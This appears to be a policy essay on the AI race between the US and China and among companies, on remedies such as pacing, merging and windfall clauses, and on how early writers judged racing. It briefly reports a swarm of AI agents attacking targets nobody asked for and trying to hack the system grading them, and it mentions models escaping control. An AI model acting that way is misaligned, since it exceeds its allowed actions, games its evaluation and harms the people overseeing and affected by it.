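Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account as the White House, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the resulting working groups were valuable because they could keep disputes from escalating.

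*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But the governments didn't say which incidents it was for or what they would have to tell each other. The White House also set limits on the dialogue. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

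A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six large American technology companies. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had already expressed reluctance at the summit to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

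Bessent was more optimistic on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models and warn each other directly of serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is another example of the security dilemma, since Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models.

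Xi called for coordination on safety at the meeting, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, still described it as planned.

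Much of the agenda for the China-US AI dialogue is about misalignment. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November round to cover what counts as a serious loss of control and how soon a country must report that a model has escaped. If alignment were free, most of those reports would be unnecessary. The channel could still help if criminals used AI to attack a power grid and the victim suspected a foreign government. But today a state whose AI breaks into a foreign network can say that the system malfunctioned, and the victim can accept this to avoid a fight. That explanation would be much harder to believe if everyone knew that AI did what its users wanted.

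The pledge on human control would still matter because it addresses the danger of letting machines decide too quickly. But it doesn't address preventive war, which humans would decide to start. To reduce that risk, the two governments would need to discuss how large a lead either would tolerate and how each could check the other's progress. Their leaders have another opportunity in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

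## Remedies that reduce one harm and increase another

A limit on how far ahead one country may get is only one way to reduce the harms of an AI race. Most proposals belong to one of five groups:

- Pacing: developers deliberately limit the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping development.
- Merging: rival projects combine into one.
- Restriction: only a few trusted users get the strongest models.
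- Wide release: almost anyone can use the strongest models, or even download them.
- Sharing the gains: whoever wins the race gives part of the proceeds to others.

The table rates each remedy against a race with no remedies, assuming alignment costs nothing. The ratings are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Remedy | Time to adapt | Concentrated power | Spread of dangerous capabilities | War between states |
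|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Better | Uncertain | Uncertain | Better |
| Merging | Uncertain | Worse | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Restriction | Uncertain | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Wide release | Uncertain | Better | Worse | Uncertain |
| Sharing the gains | Better | Uncertain | Uncertain | Better |

### Restricting the strongest models or releasing them

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals get the same model, which was the point of Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview. But a company that chooses who gets access gains power over everyone it leaves out. A hospital without access, for example, has to hope that someone with access will protect it. Wide release disperses that power but also helps criminals.

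OpenAI favours spreading AI widely, arguing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", partly because more people can then help to build defences. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to calls for a slowdown by warning against both losing control of powerful systems and concentrating AI power among a few entities. But OpenAI's best models run on its own servers, and customers can use them only as long as OpenAI lets them. This spreads the benefits of a model more than control over it. It also lets OpenAI block misuse, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

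A developer could also share a model with a moderate number of independent groups. Suppose each holder has a 50% chance of stopping any other holder that tries to seize power with the model, and a 1% chance of leaking the model to criminals. With one holder, an attempt to seize power always succeeds and the chance of a leak is 1%. With ten holders, an attempt succeeds about 0.2% of the time and the chance of a leak is about 10%. With a thousand, a leak is almost certain, and the extra holders add almost no protection against a seizure of power.

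In this example, most of the dispersal of power comes from the first few holders. But the holders have to be independent, because ten agencies that answer to the same president might act as one. Ten well-equipped groups could also have far more power than the public.

It is unclear whether restricting access to a new capability gives society more time to adapt. Restriction delays the capability's effects, but legislators learn about those effects by watching people use the capability. Wide release brings both the evidence and the harm sooner.

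Restricting access to AI technology makes war more likely if it excludes a rival state. Export controls on chips, for example, can lengthen the leader's lead, which gives the rival a reason to attack before it falls further behind. Releasing AI models widely shortens leads, but it also lets more people attack a power grid, and the victim might blame a foreign government.

### One project instead of several

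Forethought, a research group, examined what would happen if Western developers merged in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It considered three effects:

- Racing. Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might race harder against a single national project. Pooling chips and staff could lengthen the Western lead, while the loss of competition at home could shorten it.
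- Security. A government would have fewer sites to protect and more reason to help protect them. But the project would be a more valuable target, and foreign spies might start trying to break in earlier.
- Power. Whoever controlled the project would have no Western rival to check them, and the project would probably have close ties to one government.

Forethought was very unsure whether merging AI projects into one would be good overall, and tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate power. It recommended working to make the outcome go well with either one project or several, rather than pushing for a single project.

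When alignment costs nothing, the case for merging rival developers is weaker, because the only precautions competition would lead them to drop are those against misuse and theft. A merger would still concentrate power as much as it would if alignment were costly.

A merger could also alarm other states. If five equal American companies pooled their chips, the new project would have five times the computing power of any one of them. Chinese officials might see this as the kind of sudden shift in power that can make a preventive war worthwhile. A joint project between the United States and China would avoid that problem if neither country could take it over. But if someone did take it over, nobody outside the project would be strong enough to stop them.

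### Making it less bad to come second

States and companies race partly because they expect to be much worse off if they come second. Sharing the gains reduces the difference between coming first and coming second. The best-known scheme is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company that signs one promises to give away a large part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is over $1 trillion a year, so the promise costs little today. A company that had promised half of everything above 1% and later earned 3% of world output would give away 1% and keep 2%.

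In the earlier example of Abraham and colleagues' model with free alignment, the winner finished 10 points ahead of the loser. Both countries accelerated because a country that did so alone gained 2 points and gave up only 1. Suppose the winner has to transfer 3 points to the loser. The winner's lead falls from 10 points to 4, and the gain from accelerating alone falls from 2 to 0.8. Mutual restraint becomes stable because that gain is now less than the 1 point a country gives up by accelerating.

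A windfall clause discourages racing less when the money goes to charity than when it goes to the losers. If the winner gives the 3 points to charity, the difference falls only to 7 and the gain to 1.4, so both countries still accelerate. Such a clause could still do a great deal of good, for example by paying for malaria treatment.

If alignment cost nothing, companies might be less willing to sign a windfall clause, which commits them to share extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of situations, but that they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. Without the danger of misalignment, they would have one less reason to join.

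The promise also has to be credible. A court can make a company pay, at least while the company is weaker than the state, but nobody can make a dominant state pay. The same commitment problem can cause a preventive war. A partial solution is to transfer something, such as company shares, before anyone wins. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its stock market debut in November 2026. Outsiders can therefore already buy a share of its future profits. Governments could also hold stakes in each other's AI companies, though a government at war would probably confiscate its enemy's stakes.

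Even a reliable payment can't fully compensate a country for being dominated, because the country would still depend on the winner not to use AI against it. If the winner shared the AI itself, the country would depend less on the winner, but dangerous capabilities would spread further.

### Why AI companies want to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They worried mainly that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. But they also wanted time to develop security measures, and one signatory wrote that society "might not be ready" for the current rate of progress. The last two concerns would remain if alignment cost nothing.

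Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), relies more heavily on misalignment. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun human understanding and control. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

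Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If alignment were free, researchers wouldn't need that time to study it. Amodei also says that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. That argument would be just as strong if alignment were free, and the public might need to deliberate even more about systems that reliably obey their owners.

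The November essay outlines legislation for pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The legislation would also limit the speed of AI progress. Much of this would be useful even if no model were misaligned. Testers could check whether safeguards stop criminals, and evaluators could look for hidden loyalties or for executives using a model in secret.

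Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because companies' incentives differ from the public's. This would still be true if alignment cost nothing. Although a company can pay for a data breach, no court could make it pay for a war that its rapid progress helped to cause.

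Anthropic has already delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that it did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve alignment. If alignment took no work, only security would remain of those two reasons. Security alone might justify the same delay or a much shorter one, depending on which of the two tasks takes longer.

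*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up, which is a reason for pacing that has little to do with misalignment. Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve", because the same progress spread over more time would be easier to handle. But he warns that no one knows what pacing means in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending any particular way of doing it.

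### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

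One argument for the proposal holds even when alignment costs nothing. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Suppose a minister asks such a system to reform a country's pensions and receives 40,000 pages of legislation. Even if the system has tried its best to do what the minister wanted, the minister can't check the result or understand the alternatives, and may have little choice but to approve it.

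The argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. People can judge a cure for cancer by whether patients recover, even if nobody understands how it works, but they would have to live under a new constitution for years before they could judge it by its results. A single limit on capability would restrict AI in both kinds of work, while a rule that people must make certain political decisions would restrict it only where the problem is worst.

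OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, is also a poor guide to social effects. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. Faisal notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became better at hacking or replacing office workers.

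The test for the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Monitoring matters less if the models are aligned, although it can also catch people who misuse them.

Limits would keep any one developer from getting too far ahead, which could help prevent both coups and wars. But they would also let followers catch up. Open-weight models are about three months behind the leader, so they might match it if the leader waited at a limit for six months. Defenders would then have no head start when the limit was raised. That wouldn't happen if open-weight developers depended on copying the leader or had to obey the same limits, so limits have an uncertain effect on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

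### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei's most specific proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version on its own.

These waits would delay AI progress less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5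 months. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue.

These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain. But if they are roughly right, waiting periods would do little for legislators, because four months is a sixth of the 24 months our law takes.

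A waiting period could do more to limit concentrated power. In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, Lab A's first doubling of capability took eight months, each new model doubled the speed of research, and Lab B was two months behind. Now suppose that each new model has to wait before it can speed up research, counting 14 days as half a month and 60 days as two months:

| Waiting period | Lab A completes its fifth doubling | Lab A's advantage then, if both labs wait | First to five doublings, if only Lab A waits |
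|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 15.5 | 4.8 times | Lab A, by 2 months |
| 14 days | Month 16.5 | 4 times | Lab A, by 1 month |
| 60 days | Month 19 | 2.8 times | Lab B, by 1.5 months |

If both labs wait 60 days, the leader's advantage falls from 4.8 times to 2.8 times. A smaller and slower shift in power also gives a rival state less reason to attack. Neither benefit depends on misalignment, so a waiting period would be worth considering even if alignment required no extra time or resources.

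If Lab A is the only lab that waits 60 days, however, it loses the race. A 14-day wait uses up half its lead, so Anthropic can probably carry out its experiment, but not the full version of its proposal, without losing the lead. The longer wait, which was meant to disperse power, would instead give the lead to a company that refused to wait.

### Who should set the pace

Companies know most about their own models, but they also profit from fast progress. So far the US government has mostly left the decision to them. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the term he ordered the government that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump,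 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Amodei is more positive about the accord because it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. Such steps could catch an unsafe model. But internal controls and audits don't give legislators more time, and a board that oversees a company for its shareholders may welcome an increase in the company's power.

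Relying on companies to slow down would make less sense if alignment required no extra resources. Like the labs in Gan's model, they would lose their main selfish reason to do so, while the public would still need time to adapt.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). This would deal with the conflict of interest, but an assembly has no obvious way to make companies or states obey it, and it would need time to deliberate while the technology kept advancing. It might work better for choosing goals, such as how many years a country should take to automate office work, than for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

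Company leaders can reply that they are asking for laws, not for permission to regulate themselves. Amodei's November essay is mostly about legislation, and he wants to let states set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. OpenAI has asked governments to establish shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. Its November 30 proposal is vaguer. Faisal observes that it does not mention government involvement, and Constantin observes that it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

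### Rivals who keep going

Avi Parrack of Forethought argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026) that the United States can slow its AI research and stay ahead. That would answer the usual objection to pacing, which is that China wouldn't slow down too. Parrack argues that the country's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's and puts it several years ahead, whereas its research lead is only a few months. The United States could limit the computing power that companies use for research and keep using AI everywhere else. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

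Slowing American research would also slow China down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This helps only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American research, and they might do more of their own if there were less to copy.

Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States would need an agreement with China, because slowing only its own development would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume slowly. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because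 he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

If alignment were free, nobody would need those years for alignment research. But a 24-month law would still take longer than a lead of a few months, so the United States might need an agreement anyway. An agreement would be harder to get, because China would no longer have reason to fear an American loss of control. Parrack's reply might not help negotiations either, because an advantage in chips that reassures American officials could worry Chinese officials, who might ask for a limit on the use of AI as well as on research.

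### Enforcement as a source of power

An agency that can stop a company from training a model could use that power to favour companies that cooperate with the government and punish those that don't. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic with laws about supply-chain risk, and a future government could do the same with a law about the pace of AI development.

Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing risk is too immature. He would still rather trust the government than the companies, but he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, so such a limit leaves less room for favouritism.

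Free alignment would make enforcement somewhat easier to control, because officials wouldn't have to judge whether a model secretly had its own aims. They would still have to decide which organisations the rules covered, and armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably ask for an exemption. If they got one, the government could eventually have the only AI systems above the limit, all of them obedient, and no company would have a comparable system to check the government's actions.

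## What early writers feared from an AI race

Amodei's case for pacing relies mainly on misalignment, as does the usual argument against racing. Twelve well-known texts from 1986 to 2018 suggest that people have not always worried about AI races for this reason.

Early writers might have blamed an AI race for too little safety work, lost time, concentrated power, misuse or war. A writer could fear any of these harms from AI without blaming it on racing.

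### Competition as the reason nobody can stop

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mostly about nanotechnology, especially molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected AI to speed up the engineering of these machines. He thought the first state to develop them could quickly build a decisive military force, so he wanted democracies to lead in the technology.

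Drexler also worried about the pace. According to a review from Foresight International, he argued that the benefits of technology and competitive pressure drive people forward, and that a fatal error becomes more likely as they speed up. Drexler didn't think anyone could slow the pace, so he wanted people to get better at foresight.

States have always needed people to work for them, but Drexler thought advanced technology would end that need. He feared that a totalitarian state might then simply kill its citizens, a danger that has little to do with racing. Thirty-nine years later, Kulveit and colleagues made a milder version of this argument about AI.

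Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, repeated Drexler's worry in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. He argued that governments couldn't prevent superintelligence because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He didn't argue that this competition would make superintelligence hostile.

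Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was more worried about misuse. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could let individuals cause destruction on a scale that had previously required rare materials and large factories. He thought commercial competition was pushing people towards these technologies with "no plan, no control, no brakes", but he didn't think the danger came from competition itself. Someone who can make a plague at home is dangerous however slowly the technology arrived, so Joy wanted people to give up some kinds of research altogether.

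By 2009 some writers were proposing regulation to slow AI down, to allow more time to make sure that intelligent machines were safe and good for people in general. Others replied that the regulation would fail because countries would compete with one another, as they thought efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) discusses how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In this debate, competition threatens safety by defeating the regulation that would have allowed more time, even if no developer skimps on safety.

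### From military dominance to skimped safety

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) outlined a paper about arms races between states, beginning with military power. They argued that slightly better drones wouldn't upset the balance between great powers, because a state with older weapons could still deter an attack. But in an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, a state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months could end up many generations of technology ahead of its rivals. It might then be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years between rivals would not be unusual.

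Shulman and Armstrong also thought each state would take more risk of an AI accident than was good for the world, because a disaster would threaten everyone while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. The states that worried least about the danger would also be the most likely to lead. They thought people could very probably avoid such a disaster with plenty of time and a careful central effort.

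In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues, including Bostrom, published a mathematical model of an AI race. It covered only accidents, and a rival's victory appeared in it only as "enmity".

The focus on accidents may have been a matter of convenience. Modelling an accident requires a probability that falls as developers take more care, while modelling domination also requires knowing what the winner would do with its power and whether the losers would attack before it was too late. But Shulman and Armstrong may simply have modelled the outcome they considered worst. They had already given a moral reason for concentrating on accidents, which was that they thought misaligned AI could kill everyone, whereas even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

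Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a year after the model, covers more of the harms. In chapter 14 he writes that a project may move faster and invest less in controlling its AI if it fears that a rival will overtake it. A state that is falling behind might also launch a desperate attack, and the leader might expect this and attack first. He also thought that collaboration would spread the benefits more widely. Bostrom evidently still worried about war and power in 2013, so their absence from the model is poor evidence of what he and his coauthors feared.

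### The OpenAI founders' emails

A reader of Shulman and Armstrong's outline asked whether a race between companies deserved attention too. Four years later, OpenAI was founded partly out of fear that one company would win such a race.

In the first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, from May 2015, Altman tells Musk that nobody can stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) gives the same account of OpenAI's origins. The founders' private emails are public because Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI. He lost in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

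Google owned DeepMind, which Hassabis led. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted that kind of power. But Musk wrote in February 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and he wanted OpenAI to have a high sense of urgency. A developer that overestimates its competitors will hurry more than the facts justify.

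In 2017 OpenAI's founders began to suspect one another. Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares in a new for-profit company, be its chief executive and initially control its board, though he said this control would "change quickly". In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so it would be a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

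This fear doesn't depend on misalignment, since a dictator would want an obedient AGI.

The founders also worried about misalignment. In January 2016 Sutskever argued that if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI (an alignment tax), publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. In January 2018 Brockman raised a similar worry about racing, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. Yet in the same email, he expected OpenAI to be on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years.

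The emails also show founders reconsidering a different kind of safeguard under competitive pressure. They had set OpenAI up as a nonprofit that would publish its research, partly so that no single owner would control AGI. Competition gave them reasons to change this:

- In December 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was moving very fast and that a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because it lacked urgency.
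- In July 2017 he read about China's plans for AI and wrote that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and suggested a for-profit company followed at some point by a government project.
- In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google for free.

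In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Racing was only part of the reason. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing power, which it would have needed to build AGI at any pace, though perhaps not so soon. Still, competition can weaken safeguards against both concentrated power and misuse, and alignment would not protect those safeguards even if it cost nothing.

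The emails call for some caution. OpenAI chose which ones to publish while it was defending itself in court, and the lawyers on each side chose exhibits that helped their case. Brockman and Sutskever were also negotiating over who would run the company, so a warning about dictatorship may have been sincere but was also useful to them.

In July 2026 Elon Musk said he had hoped to slow the AI race, but that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped it up (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). If he is right, fear of Google's power helped accelerate the race.

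### Promises not to cut corners

AI researchers and others said much less about rivals' power in the 23 public principles for AI they drew up at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. One is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. A third is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and not just one state or organisation, but it doesn't mention racing.

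The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 divides these worries in much the same way. In the draft that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI promises not to "unduly concentrate power", but it objects to racing because there might be no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

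This promise would make the projects less likely to skimp on safety, since two projects that join forces have no reason to rush each other. But it would leave one project in control of AGI, which is what OpenAI's founders had feared from DeepMind. Requiring the other project to share OpenAI's values offers some protection, provided OpenAI judges that project's values correctly.

In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI described three ways AGI could cause harm: machines could pursue goals that their operator had specified badly, malicious people could subvert deployed systems, or the economy could grow out of control without improving people's lives. Only the first of these is misalignment. However, the only harm OpenAI attributed to a competitive race was that safety would become hard to prioritise.

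AI policy researchers in 2018 disagreed about how much to blame on racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes three sources of danger. Talk of a race can discourage careful deliberation even if nobody is racing, an actual race can encourage developers to cut corners and increase the risk of conflict, and a victory can concentrate power. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) lists a race that sacrifices safety as one risk of AI, and totalitarianism, strategic instability and job losses as separate risks.

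### The twelve texts compared

The quotations and paraphrases below are short, and some of the classifications are debatable. "Lost time" includes cases where competition prevents people from stopping or regulating a technology.

| Text | Harms linked to racing | Other fears | Quotation or paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Lost time, concentrated power | States that no longer need people | A faster pace makes a fatal error more likely |
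| Vinge, 1993 | Lost time | Extinction, governments that no longer need citizens | A ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first" |
| Joy, 2000 | Lost time | Misuse by individuals | "no plan, no control, no brakes" |
| Shulman, 2009 | Lost time | Progress too fast for people to supervise | Competing countries may defeat attempts to slow AI |
| Shulman and Armstrong, 2011 | Concentrated power, skimped safety | None separate from racing | A leader might "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals" |
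| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Skimped safety | None separate from racing | Teams finish first "by skimping on safety precautions if need be" |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 14 | Skimped safety, war, concentrated power | AI that escapes control at any pace | A state that is falling behind may attack |
| OpenAI founders' emails, 2015–2018 | Concentrated power, skimped safety | Unsafe AI built from published research | The goal is "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" |
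| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Skimped safety, war | Superintelligence that serves one state or organisation | Teams should "avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Skimped safety | Concentrated power, harmful uses | "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | Skimped safety, lost time, concentrated power, war | None separate from racing | Racing encourages "corner-cutting on safety and governance" |
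| Dafoe, 2018 | Skimped safety | Totalitarianism, job losses, strategic instability | "an AI race that sacrifices safety and other values" |

Eight of the twelve texts mention skimping on safety as a harm of racing, five mention lost time, five mention concentrated power, and three mention war. None of the writers clearly blames misuse on racing, although Joy thought competition was speeding up the technologies that people would misuse.

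This selection is small and not random. It consists of texts that people interested in AI risk still cite, so it probably favours their current concerns. The texts also aren't independent. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Armstrong and Bostrom two each. Armstrong and colleagues thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for discussions, and Dafoe worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. The selection includes no texts by military planners or Chinese officials, who might have ranked war much higher.

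### Whether misalignment came first

This history has two simple readings. In the first, people objected to racing because it would produce misaligned AI, and the other harms were afterthoughts. In the second, people originally worried about power and war, and skimping on safety became a prominent concern because it was easy to model.

There is strong evidence that misalignment was the main worry from 2011 onwards. All eight texts from those years mention skimping on safety, and three of them mention no other harm from racing. None of the four earlier writers argued that competitors would skimp on safety, though the debate that Shulman described in 2009 came close.

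Eight is also a maximum, because a worry about skimping on safety isn't always a worry about misalignment. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left the kind of disaster unspecified, though they had misaligned AI in mind as an example. The Asilomar principle on corner-cutting would also apply to a developer that released an obedient model without safeguards against its use by terrorists.

In this small sample, the oldest complaint about an AI race is lost time. Drexler, Vinge, Joy and Shulman all describe competition taking away people's time or ability to choose, though Drexler also worried about a hostile state getting ahead. War between racing states doesn't appear as a separate harm until Bostrom's 2014 book. The idea that worries about power and war came first therefore doesn't fit the earliest texts very well. It does fit the order of Shulman and Armstrong's outline, and the founders'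 emails, where Altman wanted to beat Google almost three years before Brockman warned against a close race.

Ease of modelling may explain the change between 2011 and 2013, but the Asilomar principles and the OpenAI Charter are promises written for competitors to accept, not models. Public documents about racing may concentrate on safety because two rivals can both promise not to cut corners, whereas they can't both promise to let the other win. That may be a better explanation than ease of modelling.

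The "other fears" column suggests another reason. Nine texts mention concentrated power as a danger, but only five treat it as a harm of racing. Vinge, the Asilomar signatories, OpenAI and Dafoe all worried about it without blaming a race. Even in the other five texts, the danger is mostly that the wrong side wins, and a winner that took twenty years to develop its AI would be just as powerful.

People who worried most about a rival's power had a reason to hurry, as OpenAI's founders did, so they were more likely to join the race than to write against it. People who feared misalignment had a reason to slow down, so we should expect most warnings against racing to come from them.

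### The 2021 survey and later evidence

By 2021 specialists in AI risk did not agree that misalignment was the main danger. For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused such a catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

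- A single superintelligent system with hostile goals took over the world.
- Many AI systems that sought influence gradually escaped human control.
- AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure in place of what people really care about, and people lost their say over the future.
- AI caused or worsened a devastating war.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI.

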